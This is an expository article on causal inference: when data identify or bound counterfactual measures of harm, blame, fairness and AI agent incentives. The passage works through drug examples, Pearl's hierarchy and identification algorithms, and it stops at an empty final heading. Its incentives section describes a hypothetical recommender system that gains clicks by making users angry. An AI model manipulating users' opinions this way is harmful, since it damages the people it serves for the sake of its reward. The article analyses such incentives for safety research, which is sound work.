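# Estimating counterfactual harm, blame, fairness and incentives from data

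## What it means for data to settle a counterfactual claim

A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened to the same person, or in the same situation, if something had been different. Doctors and lawyers routinely make such claims. For example, a drug harmed a patient if the patient would have been better off without it, and a driver's speeding caused a death if the victim would otherwise have lived. Researchers in AI safety and algorithmic fairness have defined harm, blame, discrimination and incentives in terms of such claims. Applying these definitions requires numerical estimates of events that did not happen. Causal inference, the branch of statistics and computer science concerned with the effects of actions, includes the study of when data make such estimates possible.

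*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive in total. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an unforeseen allergic reaction, so 80% survive here too. A randomised trial of either drug would therefore show 50% survival without treatment and 80% with it.

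Richens and colleagues argue that doctors would still favour treatment 1 because it kills nobody who would have lived without it, while treatment 2 kills some such patients. They measure harm against a default action, which here is "no treatment". The fraction harmed is the share of people who would do well under the default action and badly under the action taken. They calculate that it is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Since the two treatments have identical survival rates, these fractions cannot be calculated from the survival rates alone.

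### Potential outcomes and response types

Let Y1 be the outcome a given patient would have with the treatment, and Y0 the outcome the same patient would have without it, where 1 means survival and 0 means death. These are the patient's potential outcomes. According to Greenland and Robins (2009), in *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited*, the statistician Jerzy Neyman formalised the idea in 1923 and Donald Rubin later named it. In the usual version, a patient has both values from the start, and treatment determines which one is observed without changing either.

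With two possible outcomes there are four possible pairs, and so four response types. The shares below follow from the model of Richens and colleagues.

| Response type | Y0 (untreated) | Y1 (treated) | Share under treatment 1 | Share under treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always well | survives | survives | 50% | 40% |
| Never well | dies | dies | 20% | 10% |
| Helped | dies | survives | 30% | 40% |
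| Harmed | survives | dies | 0% | 10% |

In both columns, the "always well" and "helped" rows add up to 80%, the survival rate with treatment, and the "always well" and "harmed" rows add up to 50%, the survival rate without it. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients but harms only 10%, because half of the people it kills would have died of the disease anyway.

A medical record contains an action, A, and an outcome, Y, but not the patient's response type. The consistency rule, Y = Y(A), links the record to the potential outcomes, so the recorded outcome is Y1 for a treated patient and Y0 for an untreated one. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, point out that the rule presupposes a well-defined action. Their example of an ill-defined one is "being obese", since people reach the same body mass index in many ways and these may affect the heart differently. The notation also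 presupposes that one person's outcome does not depend on what other people receive, which is false for many vaccines.

Given the rule, each record shows only one of a patient's two outcomes, the one with treatment or the one without. A treated patient who survived may be "always well" or "helped", and a treated patient who died may be "never well" or "harmed". Statisticians call the inability to observe both outcomes the fundamental problem of causal inference.

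Greenland and Robins acknowledge that critics have vigorously attacked the assumption that outcomes are fixed traits. They note that one can drop it by giving each person two probabilities of survival instead of two definite outcomes. The four response types, however, require definite outcomes.

### The model behind the numbers

The table's shares come from a structural causal model, which is a set of functions that produce each variable from its causes and background noise, together with the probability distribution of that noise. To represent an action, one replaces the function that determines the treatment with a fixed value and leaves the other functions unchanged. A patient's potential outcome under the action is the outcome the altered model yields for that patient.

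In the model of Richens and colleagues, the noise consists of three hidden traits. Half of the patients are robust, which means that they would recover without help. Some 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. The functions are short:

- An untreated patient survives if robust.
- A patient on treatment 1 survives if robust or not resistant.
- A patient on treatment 2 survives if not allergic.

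Treatment 1 would harm a patient only if the patient were robust and died on the drug. The model contains no such patients, so the fraction harmed is 0. Treatment 2 harms patients who are both robust and allergic, and their share is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

That multiplication is valid only if the traits are independent of one another, as Richens and colleagues assume. They could easily be related, since a vigorous immune system might both protect people from the disease and provoke the allergic reaction. The fraction harmed would be 0.2 if every allergic patient would have survived without treatment, 0 if the disease would have killed them all anyway, and could take any value in between. In all of these cases, survival would still be 50% without treatment and 80% with it. The figure of 0 for treatment 1 also depends on information beyond the survival rates, namely the statement that the drug works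 in such a way that it has no effect in the patients it fails to cure.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. Suppose a patient did not take a drug and died. A question about seeing is how often patients with the same record who did not take the drug survive. A question about doing is what this patient's chance of survival would have been, judged before the outcome was known, if a doctor had given the drug as a matter of policy. A question about imagining is whether this patient, who died without the drug, would have lived with it.

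The answers can conflict. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a model in which a quarter of the population is naturally resistant to a disease. Only resistant people develop high blood pressure, and doctors usually prescribe a drug to patients with high blood pressure. The drug saves all resistant people and kills everyone else. Without it, 70% of resistant people and 30% of the others survive.

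In this population's records, 74% of the people who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. Of the patients who did not take the drug and died, about 2% would have lived if they had taken it. The doctors in this model were choosing well which patients to treat.

Doing and imagining are the two levels that people most often confuse. Wang and colleagues separate them with an example from an earlier textbook, in which a player is offered $10,000 for correctly guessing a coin flip, guesses heads and loses. As a policy, guessing tails is no better than guessing heads, so the effect of the choice is zero. But given that this player guessed heads and lost, guessing tails would have won the $10,000.

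Each level needs its own kind of information. Observational data, which record what happened when people chose actions as they normally would, are enough to answer questions about seeing. Experimental data, from trials that assign actions at random, answer questions about doing. According to Pearl's note *3 layer causal hierarchy*, questions about imagining require a structural causal model or at least some of its properties. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from a lower level almost never determine every answer at a higher one.

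### Identified quantities and sharp bounds

A quantity is identified if it has the same value in every causal model that fits the data and the stated assumptions. Here "the data" means the exact probabilities from which the observations come, which is more than any real dataset provides. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, who introduced the term "identification" in 1949, assumed that the researcher already knows these probabilities. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski, 2022) describes what can be learned under this assumption as an upper limit on what anyone can learn from a finite sample.

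To prove that a quantity is not identified, it is enough to find two models that imply all the same data but different values for the quantity. Bareinboim and colleagues do this for the question of whether a patient, S, who took a treatment and died, would have lived without it. Half of the patients in S's population take the treatment, and half of the patients survive. The survival rate is the same with and without the treatment, both in the records and in a randomised trial.

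In one model, survival depends only on a hidden trait that half of the population has, and treatment has no effect, so the probability that S would have survived untreated is 0. In the other model, people with the trait survive only if treated, and people without it survive only if untreated, so that probability is 1. No record or trial result distinguishes the two models. In terms of response types, the first population is half "always well" and half "never well", while the second is half "helped" and half "harmed".

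When a quantity is not identified, data may still narrow it down. Sharp bounds are the ends of the narrowest interval that contains every value consistent with the data and the stated assumptions. Econometricians use a slightly more general notion, the sharp identification region. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes it as the set of values that could have produced the observed distribution under some process the assumptions permit. A wider interval that contains the sharp one is still correct, but it includes values that the data and assumptions rule out. An analyst who reports a narrower interval has relied on an unstated assumption. For patient S the sharp bounds are 0 and 1, so the data do not narrow the range at all.

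Whether a quantity is identified depends on the available data and assumptions. A trial of treatment 2 identifies the survival rate under each action, and therefore the 30-percentage-point difference between them. That difference equals the percentage of patients helped minus the percentage harmed, which is 30 − 0 for treatment 1 and 40 − 10 for treatment 2. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default action. The trial therefore identifies the difference between the shares helped and harmed, but not either share. If we also assume that allergy is independent of robustness, the share harmed is identified as 10%, though this estimate is only as credible as the assumption.

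Occasionally a trial is enough by itself. If every treated patient lived and every untreated patient died, all the patients would have to be of the "helped" type, and we would need no assumption about hidden traits.

### Small samples, confounding and the missing outcome

An estimate of a counterfactual quantity can be unreliable because there are too few data, because of confounding, or because we never observe the same person under two actions. The remedies for these problems have little in common, though people often group all three as "uncertainty".

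In a trial with twenty patients on treatment 2, the number of survivors might well be 14 or 18 when the true rate implies 16. Enrolling more patients reduces the error in the estimated survival rate. Manski distinguishes this sampling error from an identification problem, which does not shrink with more data of the same kind. Reducing an identification problem requires stronger assumptions or a different kind of data.

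Confounding occurs when an action's effect is mixed with differences that existed beforehand. The drug in the blood-pressure example looked excellent because doctors gave it mostly to people with natural resistance, who were more likely to survive with or without it. An analyst with the blood-pressure readings could recover the true figures of 25% and 40% by comparing treated and untreated patients within each blood-pressure group. Without the readings, the analyst faces unmeasured confounding, in which an unrecorded factor influences both the action and the outcome. A randomised trial removes the problem because it assigns the drug by chance, so resistance doesn't affect who takes it.

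Greenland and Robins stress, however, that randomisation describes how patients are assigned and guarantees nothing about the particular groups that result. A fair procedure can still put more of the older patients in one group. Such chance imbalances matter less as a trial grows, so in practice they belong with the problem of small samples.

An ordinary randomised trial, even with unlimited participants, gives each person one action and so reveals only one of their potential outcomes. It therefore cannot reveal the cross-world dependence, which is how strongly a person's outcome under one action is associated with the same person's outcome under another. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) illustrates this with two groups of patients that have the same survival rates, 40% untreated and 60% treated. The treatment helps 20% of people and harms nobody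 in one group, but helps 50% and harms 30% in the other. A trial in either group would show a gain of 20 percentage points in survival.

As Wu and Wang put it, assumptions about cross-world dependence are untestable from the observed data, so they have to be justified by knowledge of the subject. A narrow confidence interval around an estimated fraction harmed can therefore mislead, because it narrows as patients are added even if the assumptions are wrong. Increasing a trial of treatment 2 from a thousand patients to a billion would not help determine whether the fraction harmed is 0, 0.1 or 0.2. Even an analyst who knew the share of each response type would not know which type a particular patient was.

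Some statisticians conclude that this is the wrong quantity to estimate. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, contrast it with an "interventionist" definition, under which a treatment is harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of the standard care. A trial can identify harm in this sense, because the definition depends only on the distribution of outcomes under each treatment, not on how outcomes are paired within a person. By this definition neither drug in the opening example does harm, since both raise survival by 30 points. The definition also makes the two drugs equivalent, so anyone who shares the doctors' preference for treatment 1 has to justify it on other grounds or accept a quantity that the trial cannot identify.

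## Which measures of harm, blame, fairness and incentive are counterfactual

Calling a drug harmful may mean that many people die on it, that more people die on it than would die without it, or that some people who die on it would have lived without it. With Y1 and Y0 as before, the corresponding quantities are P(Y1=0), P(Y1=0) − P(Y0=0), and P(Y0=1, Y1=0). A trial gives the first two quantities but not the third. Definitions of blame, fairness and incentives are similarly ambiguous, so an analyst has to write the claim as a formula before looking for data.

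A claim's formula shows which of Pearl's levels the claim belongs to. If the formula has no potential outcomes, as in P(Y=0 | A=1), the claim is about seeing. If it has potential outcomes but each probability concerns only one action, the claim is about doing, and a trial with an arm for each action can estimate each probability. If any probability combines what would happen to the same person under two actions, the claim is about imagining.

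An expression can combine two potential outcomes even when its notation shows only one. P(Y0=1 | A=1, Y=0) shows only Y0, but it also involves Y1, because a treated patient's recorded outcome is Y1. P(Y0=1 | A=1), the chance that people who chose the treatment would have survived without it, involves only one potential outcome. It is still counterfactual because it combines a person's actual choice with the outcome under a different choice.

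### Harm as a loss

To measure harm, Richens and colleagues choose a default action a₀, a utility function U for the person affected, and a causal model. Suppose the person received action a in circumstances x and had outcome y. The harm is then

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(a₀)=y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(a₀, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

where Y(a₀) is the person's outcome under the default action and the sum runs over its possible values y*. The first factor is the probability that the default would have led to y*, given everything known about the case, including how it turned out. The second is the utility lost, or zero if the default would have been no better. To judge an action in advance, one averages h over the outcomes the action might have.

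Let utility be 1 for survival and 0 for death, with no treatment as the default. The second factor is 1 for a patient who died and would have survived untreated, and 0 for everyone else. For a patient whom treatment 2 kills, the harm is 0.5, the chance that the patient would have survived untreated. The average harm over all treated patients is P(Y0=1, Y1=0), the fraction harmed. For treatment 2 it is 0.1, though a trial can usually only bound this fraction. If outcomes have more than two values, such as years of life, the formula gives an average loss instead of a share of people.

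### Harm as a bad outcome

One can also call an outcome harmful without asking what would have happened otherwise. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that blocks an AI system's action if the probability of harm is too high. Nobody knows which theory of the world is correct, so they bound the risk by looking at theories that are both plausible and pessimistic. Harm is any event H that either happens or does not. In their worked example, an agent in state s is considering action a, and

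P(H=1 | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × P(H=1 | s′),

where the sum runs over the states s′ that might come next. This is the chance of reaching a harmful state. If that state is a patient's death, the figure is 0.2 for both drugs and 0.5 for no treatment, and a trial can measure all three.

Bengio and colleagues deliberately leave the definition of H open, so a designer could define it as counterfactual harm. Their guarantee for independent observations might then fail. It requires the evidence to eventually favour the true theory over its rivals, so they assume that no two theories assign the same probabilities to all observations. But theories that imply different fractions of people harmed can assign the same probabilities to all trial records, and then no amount of trial data would favour the true one.

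### Harm as actual causation

The formula of Richens and colleagues finds no harm to the patients whom treatment 2 killed before the disease could. Many people would disagree. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, offer a definition that fits the opposing judgement. An action x harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- The outcome o has a utility below some default utility.
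- Doing x rather than some alternative x′ caused o rather than a better outcome o′.

"Caused" here has the meaning given in Halpern's theory of actual causation, which concerns whether one particular event caused another. Roughly, x caused o if switching to x′ would have produced o′ while certain other variables kept their actual values. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. He would have died even without the heart attack, so comparing the outcomes with and without it shows no harm. But the cannonball did not kill him, and if we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death.

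To apply this definition, an analyst needs all the equations of the causal model and the background facts of the particular case. Even the joint distribution of Y0 and Y1 would not be enough, because it does not show whether the drug or the disease killed a patient who would have died either way.

*Quantifying Harm* (2022), a follow-up by the same authors, calculates the harm done by the two drugs. It sets the default utility at that of being cured, treats each drug as an alternative to the other, and assumes that their effects are independent. Treatment 2 harms the 20% of patients who die on it. Of the 20% who die on treatment 1, four-fifths would have survived on treatment 2, so treatment 1 harms 16%. Richens and colleagues put the harm at 10% for treatment 2 and 0 for treatment 1. Both papers conclude that treatment 1 is less harmful, but someone weighing harm against price or convenience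 could easily choose differently depending on which figures they used.

Richens and colleagues can handle cases like Batman's with a version of their formula that counts only the effects along causal paths the modeller chooses. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom. Richens and colleagues reply that using actual causation to define harm leads to finding harm where there is none. They describe an officer who decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried to save him, and another shoots him because the officer doesn't try. The soldier would have died either way, but if we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have worked, so the officer's decision counts as a cause of the death.

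### Choosing the default

If Alice keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to Bob, few people would say she harms him. Richens and colleagues get this result by making "keep the clubs" the default action. If Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, so keeping them harms him.

The same applies to a patient who receives no treatment and dies. For a bystander with no duty of care, the default is to do nothing, so the harm is 0. If a doctor's guidelines call for treatment 1, that is the default, and the harm is 0.6 because, in the model described earlier, 60% of the patients who die untreated would have survived on treatment 1. With this default, the expected harm of treatment 2 is the share of patients who would survive on treatment 1 but die on treatment 2, which is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 instead of 0.1.

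Beckers and colleagues think "no treatment" is a bad default because a hospital that treated nobody would then harm nobody. They also point out that under the formula of Richens and colleagues, an agent who takes the default action can never do harm, even though a doctor who follows the guidelines may prescribe a drug that causes a rare and terrible reaction. Richens and colleagues answer that anyone who asks whether the drug harmed this patient is implicitly comparing it with no treatment, whatever the guidelines recommend. They liken the default to the control arm of a trial, which the researcher has to choose.

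A harm figure is hard to interpret unless its author names the default action used for comparison. The choice of default also affects which data are relevant. If the default is no treatment, a trial that compares two drugs without an untreated arm does not even identify P(Y0=1). Replacing the default action with a default utility does not avoid the problem. On the account of Beckers and colleagues, failing to tip a waiter is harmful in the United States but not in countries where nobody expects a tip.

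### Blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, measure an agent's blame for a bad outcome φ by comparing the chosen action a with an alternative a′:

δ = max{0, P(φ under a) − P(φ under a′)}.

They multiply δ by (N − c)/N, where c is the extra cost of a′ to the agent (zero if a′ costs no more than the action taken) and N is a number larger than the cost of any action. The smaller N is, the more an extra cost reduces the blame. If Bob could have saved Tom only by dying himself, δ is 1, but with N = 10 and an extra cost of 9, his blameworthiness is 0.1. The agent's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value across all alternatives a′.

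Each probability in δ involves one action, so δ is an interventional measure. Both δ and the harm formula use a "max" to set negative values to zero, but at different stages. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner subtract one overall probability from another, then set the result to zero if it is negative. Richens and colleagues compare each person's two outcomes and set negative differences to zero before averaging. For deaths on treatment 2, compared with no treatment, δ is max{0, 0.2 − 0.5} = 0, while the expected harm is 0.1. A trial is enough to estimate δ because the calculation doesn't require pairing each person's two outcomes.

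The probability of necessity is the probability that an event would not have happened without the action, given that both occurred. If Y=1 now means that the event happened, it is P(Y0=0 | A=1, Y=1). For a patient who took treatment 2 and died, the probability that they would have lived without it is 0.5, the same as the harm of that death. This is consistent with the doctor's blameworthiness of 0 relative to giving nothing, because blameworthiness concerns the choice as it looked beforehand, while the probability of necessity takes the death into account.

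Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a degree of responsibility for outcomes with many contributors. An action's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change for the outcome to depend on the action. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote was decisive, so k is 0 and each supporter has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change first, so each supporter has responsibility 1/6. The probability of necessity would be 0 for every voter in the 11–0 election, since changing any single vote would not have changed the result.

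These definitions also differ in whose probabilities they use:

- Responsibility involves no probabilities, because Chockler and Halpern assume that all the relevant facts are known.
- The probability of necessity uses the true probabilities in the population, given what happened.
- Blameworthiness uses a probability distribution from before the action, usually the agent's own beliefs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow an analyst to substitute the beliefs that the agent should have had, for instance when a doctor neglected to read the warnings supplied with a drug.
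- Chockler and Halpern have a separate measure called blame, which is the responsibility that the agent should expect to bear, given the agent's beliefs.

A firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, illustrates the difference between responsibility and blame. Nobody knows which one has them. After the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10.

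Trial data may be the wrong evidence for a judgement of blame. If a trial revealed a drug's dangers only after the doctor prescribed it, the trial's figures are relevant to the probability of necessity but not to the doctor's blameworthiness. To judge blame, an investigator needs evidence of what the doctor believed, or of what the medical literature contained at the time. Judging people by their beliefs can also assign them too little blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that if every fisherman justifiably believes that the others will overfish, each may have very little blame for the collapse of the stock. They suggest that one could first assess the group as though it were a single agent, and then divide the blame among its members.

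### Fairness

The simplest test of fairness compares how often two groups receive a decision. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) gives an invented example in which this test misleads. A school system fires 5.8% of teachers whose classes start the year with low scores and 5.8% of those whose classes start with high scores, but the location of the school affects both the scores and the firings. If every teacher had a low-scoring class, the system would fire 13% of them, compared with about 4.4% if every teacher had a high-scoring class. The difference between these two rates is the total effect, which is an interventional quantity.

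Even a total effect of zero can hide unfair decisions. A system that favours women for some jobs and men for others may have no effect on average, though many applicants would have received a different answer had their gender been different. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, set a condition for the individual. Let S be a protected attribute, X the other recorded features, and D(s) the decision the person would receive if S were s. A decision rule is counterfactually fair if, for every possible decision d and every other value s′,

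P(D(s)=d | S=s, X=x) = P(D(s′)=d | S=s, X=x).

Both sides are about people whose actual record is s and x. On the right-hand side, we imagine changing the attribute and letting the change affect everything that depends on it, which may include X. If the rule is deterministic and uses only S and X, the left-hand side is 0 or 1. The right-hand side must equal it, so everyone with that record would have received the same decision if their attribute had been different.

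Makhlouf and colleagues also discuss the probability that a white applicant who got a job would still have got it if they had not been white. One minus this probability is a probability of necessity, with race as the cause and the job offer as the event.

A person's attribute can affect a decision by several routes, some of which may be fair. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of its male applicants and 34% of its female applicants, but each department admitted men and women at about the same rate. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) distinguishes the direct effect of gender on admission from its indirect effect through the choice of department. Using gender itself to decide admission would be discriminatory, but using the department might be acceptable.

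To write this down, let s₀ stand for women, s₁ for men, and M for the department. Let D(s₁, M(s₀)) be the decision an applicant would receive if the university treated the applicant as a man but the applicant chose the department that he or she would have chosen as a woman. The gap in admission rates is then the sum of three parts:

- **Direct effect:** P(D(s₁, M(s₀))=1 | s₀) − P(D(s₀)=1 | s₀). This is how much women's admission rate would change if the university treated them as men and they applied to the same departments.
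- **Indirect effect:** P(D(s₁)=1 | s₀) − P(D(s₁, M(s₀))=1 | s₀). This is the further change if they also applied to the departments they would have chosen as men.
- **Spurious effect:** P(D(s₁)=1 | s₁) − P(D(s₁)=1 | s₀). This part is not an effect of gender at all. It would arise if, say, the male applicants happened to be older and the university favoured older applicants.

Suppose one department admits 60% of its applicants and another admits 20%, regardless of gender, and that 60% of men but only 35% of women apply to the first. The overall admission rates are then 44% for men and 34% for women, as at Berkeley. If there are no hidden factors, the direct and spurious effects are 0 and the indirect effect accounts for the whole 10-point gap. The university would pass a test for direct discrimination but fail the condition of Kusner and colleagues, because some women would have applied to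 the easier department had they been men.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, combine many of these measures in a single formula. The analyst chooses some facts o about a person and a set π of causal routes, and calculates

P(D=1 with s₁ acting along π and s₀ along all other routes | o) − P(D(s₀)=1 | o).

The formula measures the total effect when it conditions on no facts and π contains all routes. If it instead conditions on the person's full record, counterfactual fairness requires the effect to be zero. If π contains only the direct route, the formula measures direct discrimination. Calling a system "causally fair" therefore tells us little unless we know which facts and routes the audit covered.

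### Incentives

Safety researchers want to know whether an AI system gains by influencing something, such as its users' opinions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) consider an agent that makes a single decision D to maximise its expected utility U. They separately define what the agent would like to control, what it gains by influencing, and what it reacts to, and they provide tests that need only the causal graph.

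A variable V has positive value of control if the agent could do better by setting V as well as choosing D. In symbols,

max E[U(g)] > max E[U],

where g is a new rule for setting V, the left-hand maximum is over both rules and policies, and the right-hand one is over policies alone. Each expectation describes one way of running the system, so this is a question about doing.

The agent may have no means of influencing V, however. A recommender that earns a reward for clicks might do better if all its users spoke English, but showing them different posts will not change their native language. Everitt and colleagues therefore define an instrumental control incentive. Let U[V(d)] be the utility if V took the value it would have had under another decision d, while the agent's actual decision stayed the same. The incentive exists if, for some d and every optimal policy,

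E(U[V(d)] | what the agent observes) ≠ E(U | what the agent observes).

Suppose a recommender's best policy is to show inflammatory posts, which make a user angry, and the angry user clicks on six of them. If the recommender had shown neutral posts, the user would have stayed calm, and a calm user would click on only four of the inflammatory posts. Combining the inflammatory posts from the first world with the calm opinions from the second lowers the recommender's utility from 6 to 4, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive over the user's opinions.

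A variable V has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, some change g to V would alter the agent's decision D in some state ε of the background noise, so that D(g, ε) ≠ D(ε). The noise is the same on both sides, so this compares two decisions in the same situation. Average behaviour can hide the difference. For example, an agent might be rewarded for correctly reporting whether two fair coins match. If we force the first coin to land heads, the agent still reports a match half the time, but on any particular toss, turning over the first coin would change the report. Everitt and colleagues prove that a protected attribute has a response incentive exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to it.

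### Classification of the measures

In the table, "same person" also covers the same situation for an AI agent. The last column is "yes" if the measure combines results from two different actions or attribute values, including intermediate results such as the choice of department.

| Measure | Formula | Level | Joins two outcomes of the same person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm as a bad outcome | P(H=1 under a) | Doing | No |
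| Counterfactual harm | Average of max{0, U(default) − U(action)} over people; P(Y0=1, Y1=0) in the binary case | Imagining | Yes |
| Harm as actual causation | Utility below the default, and a rather than a′ caused the worse outcome | Imagining | Yes, with other facts held fixed |
| Degree of blameworthiness | max{0, P(φ under a) − P(φ under a′)} × (N − c)/N | Doing | No |
| Probability of necessity | P(Y0=0 given A=1, Y=1) | Imagining | Yes |
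| Degree of responsibility | 1/(k+1) | Imagining | Yes, after k other changes |
| Equal decision rates | P(D=1 given s₁) = P(D=1 given s₀) | Seeing | No |
| Total effect | P(D(s₁)=1) − P(D(s₀)=1) | Doing | No |
| Counterfactual fairness | P(D(s)=d given s, x) = P(D(s′)=d given s, x) | Imagining | Yes |
| Direct effect | P(D(s₁, M(s₀))=1 given s₀) − P(D(s₀)=1 given s₀) | Imagining | Yes |
| Indirect effect | P(D(s₁)=1 given s₀) − P(D(s₁, M(s₀))=1 given s₀) | Imagining | Yes |
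| Spurious effect | P(D(s₁)=1 given s₁) − P(D(s₁)=1 given s₀) | Imagining | No, it joins actual group and outcome |
| Value of control | max E[U(g)] > max E[U] | Doing | No |
| Instrumental control incentive | E(U[V(d)] given observations) ≠ E(U given observations) | Imagining | Yes |
| Response incentive | D(g, ε) ≠ D(ε) for some g and ε, under every optimal policy | Imagining | Yes |

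## Testing whether a quantity can be computed from data

After writing a claim as a formula, an analyst needs to know whether the available data could determine its value. Several algorithms test this by taking a set of causal assumptions and a list of the kinds of data available, and returning either a formula for computing the quantity from such data or a proof that no such formula exists. They do not use the data, so the analyst can run them before collecting any.

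A quantity that passes the test is identifiable, which means that data of the listed kinds would determine it whatever their values. This is stricter than requiring that one particular dataset determine it. The fraction harmed fails the test because trial data determine it only in exceptional cases, such as when every treated patient lives and every untreated patient dies.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

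Causal assumptions are necessary because data alone are almost never enough. Bareinboim and colleagues make this precise in their causal hierarchy theorem, which covers all structural causal models of a fixed set of observable variables, each with finitely many values. For a given model, a higher level of Pearl's hierarchy "collapses" to a lower one if every model that matches it on the lower level's probabilities also matches it on the higher level's. For example, if the counterfactual level collapsed to the interventional level, experiments would answer every counterfactual question about that model. The theorem shows that the set of models with any collapse has measure zero.

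Each model can be described by a list of its counterfactual probabilities, which makes it a point in a space with many dimensions. The models with a collapse take up no volume in that space, just as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper. A model drawn at random from a smooth probability distribution over the space therefore has zero probability of being one of them.

But Bareinboim and colleagues do describe one such model, in which a fair coin determines X, and Y copies X. Any model with the same experimental results must also make Y copy X in every case, so those results settle every counterfactual question. After even a slight change to the model, they may not. For example, if 99% of treated patients and 1% of untreated patients survived a disease, anywhere from 0 to 1% of patients could be of the "harmed" type.

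The proof relies on similar small changes. Bareinboim and colleagues take two states of the background noise in which some potential outcome differs, and swap those outcomes with a small probability. This changes how outcomes pair up across actions without changing any experimental result. For the step from seeing to doing, they prove the stronger result that no model has a collapse. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, reach a similar conclusion using a different notion of size. They show that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" (topologically negligible) set of models.

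"Almost never" describes volume in a mathematical space, not how often a collapse occurs in nature. Models in which one variable has no effect on another also have measure zero, yet a doctor can be confident that the colour of a pill's box does not affect blood pressure. The theorem also concerns the collapse of a whole level, so lower-level data may still determine particular quantities. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result, since much of causal inference consists of finding modest assumptions that make up for the missing data.

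### The test, step by step

Analysts usually state these assumptions in a causal diagram. An arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and a two-headed arrow joins variables that share a hidden cause. Each arrow that the analyst leaves out is an assumption. In *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) acknowledge that analysts cannot in general learn the diagram from observational data, so someone has to supply it. They argue that this is often much easier than supplying the functions of the full model.

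Suppose a drug prevents deaths only by lowering cholesterol. Frail people are more likely to take the drug and more likely to die, but frailty has no effect on cholesterol and nobody has recorded it. The diagram is drug → cholesterol → survival, with a two-headed arrow between drug and survival. Let A be the drug, M cholesterol (1 if low) and Y survival. We have observational records and want P(Y(a)=1), the survival rate if everyone took action a.

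1. **Expand the query to its ancestors.** Add the variables that help to produce the outcome under the action. Here that means M(a), the cholesterol a person would have under action a. The query becomes the sum over m of P(M(a)=m, Y(a)=1).
2. **Write each variable as a response to its direct causes.** Survival depends directly only on cholesterol, so when M(a)=m we can replace Y(a) with Y(m). Each term becomes P(M(a)=m, Y(m)=1).
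3. **Split the result into factors.** Variables stay in the same factor if a chain of two-headed arrows connects them. Cholesterol and survival share no hidden cause, so each term splits into P(M(a)=m) × P(Y(m)=1).
4. **Match each factor to the data.** Treating the records in the same way gives P(M(a)=m) = P(M=m | A=a), which is the first factor. It also gives P(A=a′, Y(m)=1) = P(Y=1 | M=m, A=a′) × P(A=a′). Adding this up over a′ gives the second factor.
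5. **Put the factors back together.** The answer is

P(Y(a)=1) = Σₘ P(M=m | A=a) × Σₐ′ P(Y=1 | M=m, A=a′) P(A=a′).

This is the front-door formula, a classic result that Raghavan and Bareinboim use to check their algorithm. Suppose that half the population takes the drug, and that 80% of those who take it have low cholesterol, compared with 20% of the others. Among people with low cholesterol, 60% of those on the drug and 80% of the others survive. Among people with high cholesterol, the figures are 30% and 50%. In the records, 54% of people who took the drug survived, compared with 56% of those who didn't, which makes the drug look slightly dangerous. The formula gives 64% survival if everyone took the drug and 46% if nobody did.

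Without the cholesterol readings, the same question cannot be answered from the data. The diagram shrinks to drug → survival with a two-headed arrow between them, and the records contain each person's survival only under the action that person chose. Summing over A would mix the survival of some people with the drug and others without it. Raghavan and Bareinboim call this obstruction a counterfactual hedge: the data include extra variables, and we cannot sum any of them out because each one's value fixes the conditions under which we observe the next.

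A hedge proves that the factor cannot be computed from the data, because Raghavan and Bareinboim show how to turn any hedge into two models that produce the same data but give different values for the factor. In the drug example, suppose half of the people take the drug and everyone in the records survives. In one model, people die if and only if someone makes them do the opposite of what they would have chosen. In the other, nobody dies under any policy. Giving everyone the drug would kill half the population in the first model and nobody in the second, and we can't tell from the records which model is right.

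An algorithm is "complete" if it fails only when such a pair of models exists, so that when it fails, no other method could succeed with the same diagram and data. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the diagram, so computation is not a serious obstacle. The proofs assume that each variable has finitely many values, that the diagram has no loops, and that no combination of values has probability zero.

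### Which data the algorithms accept

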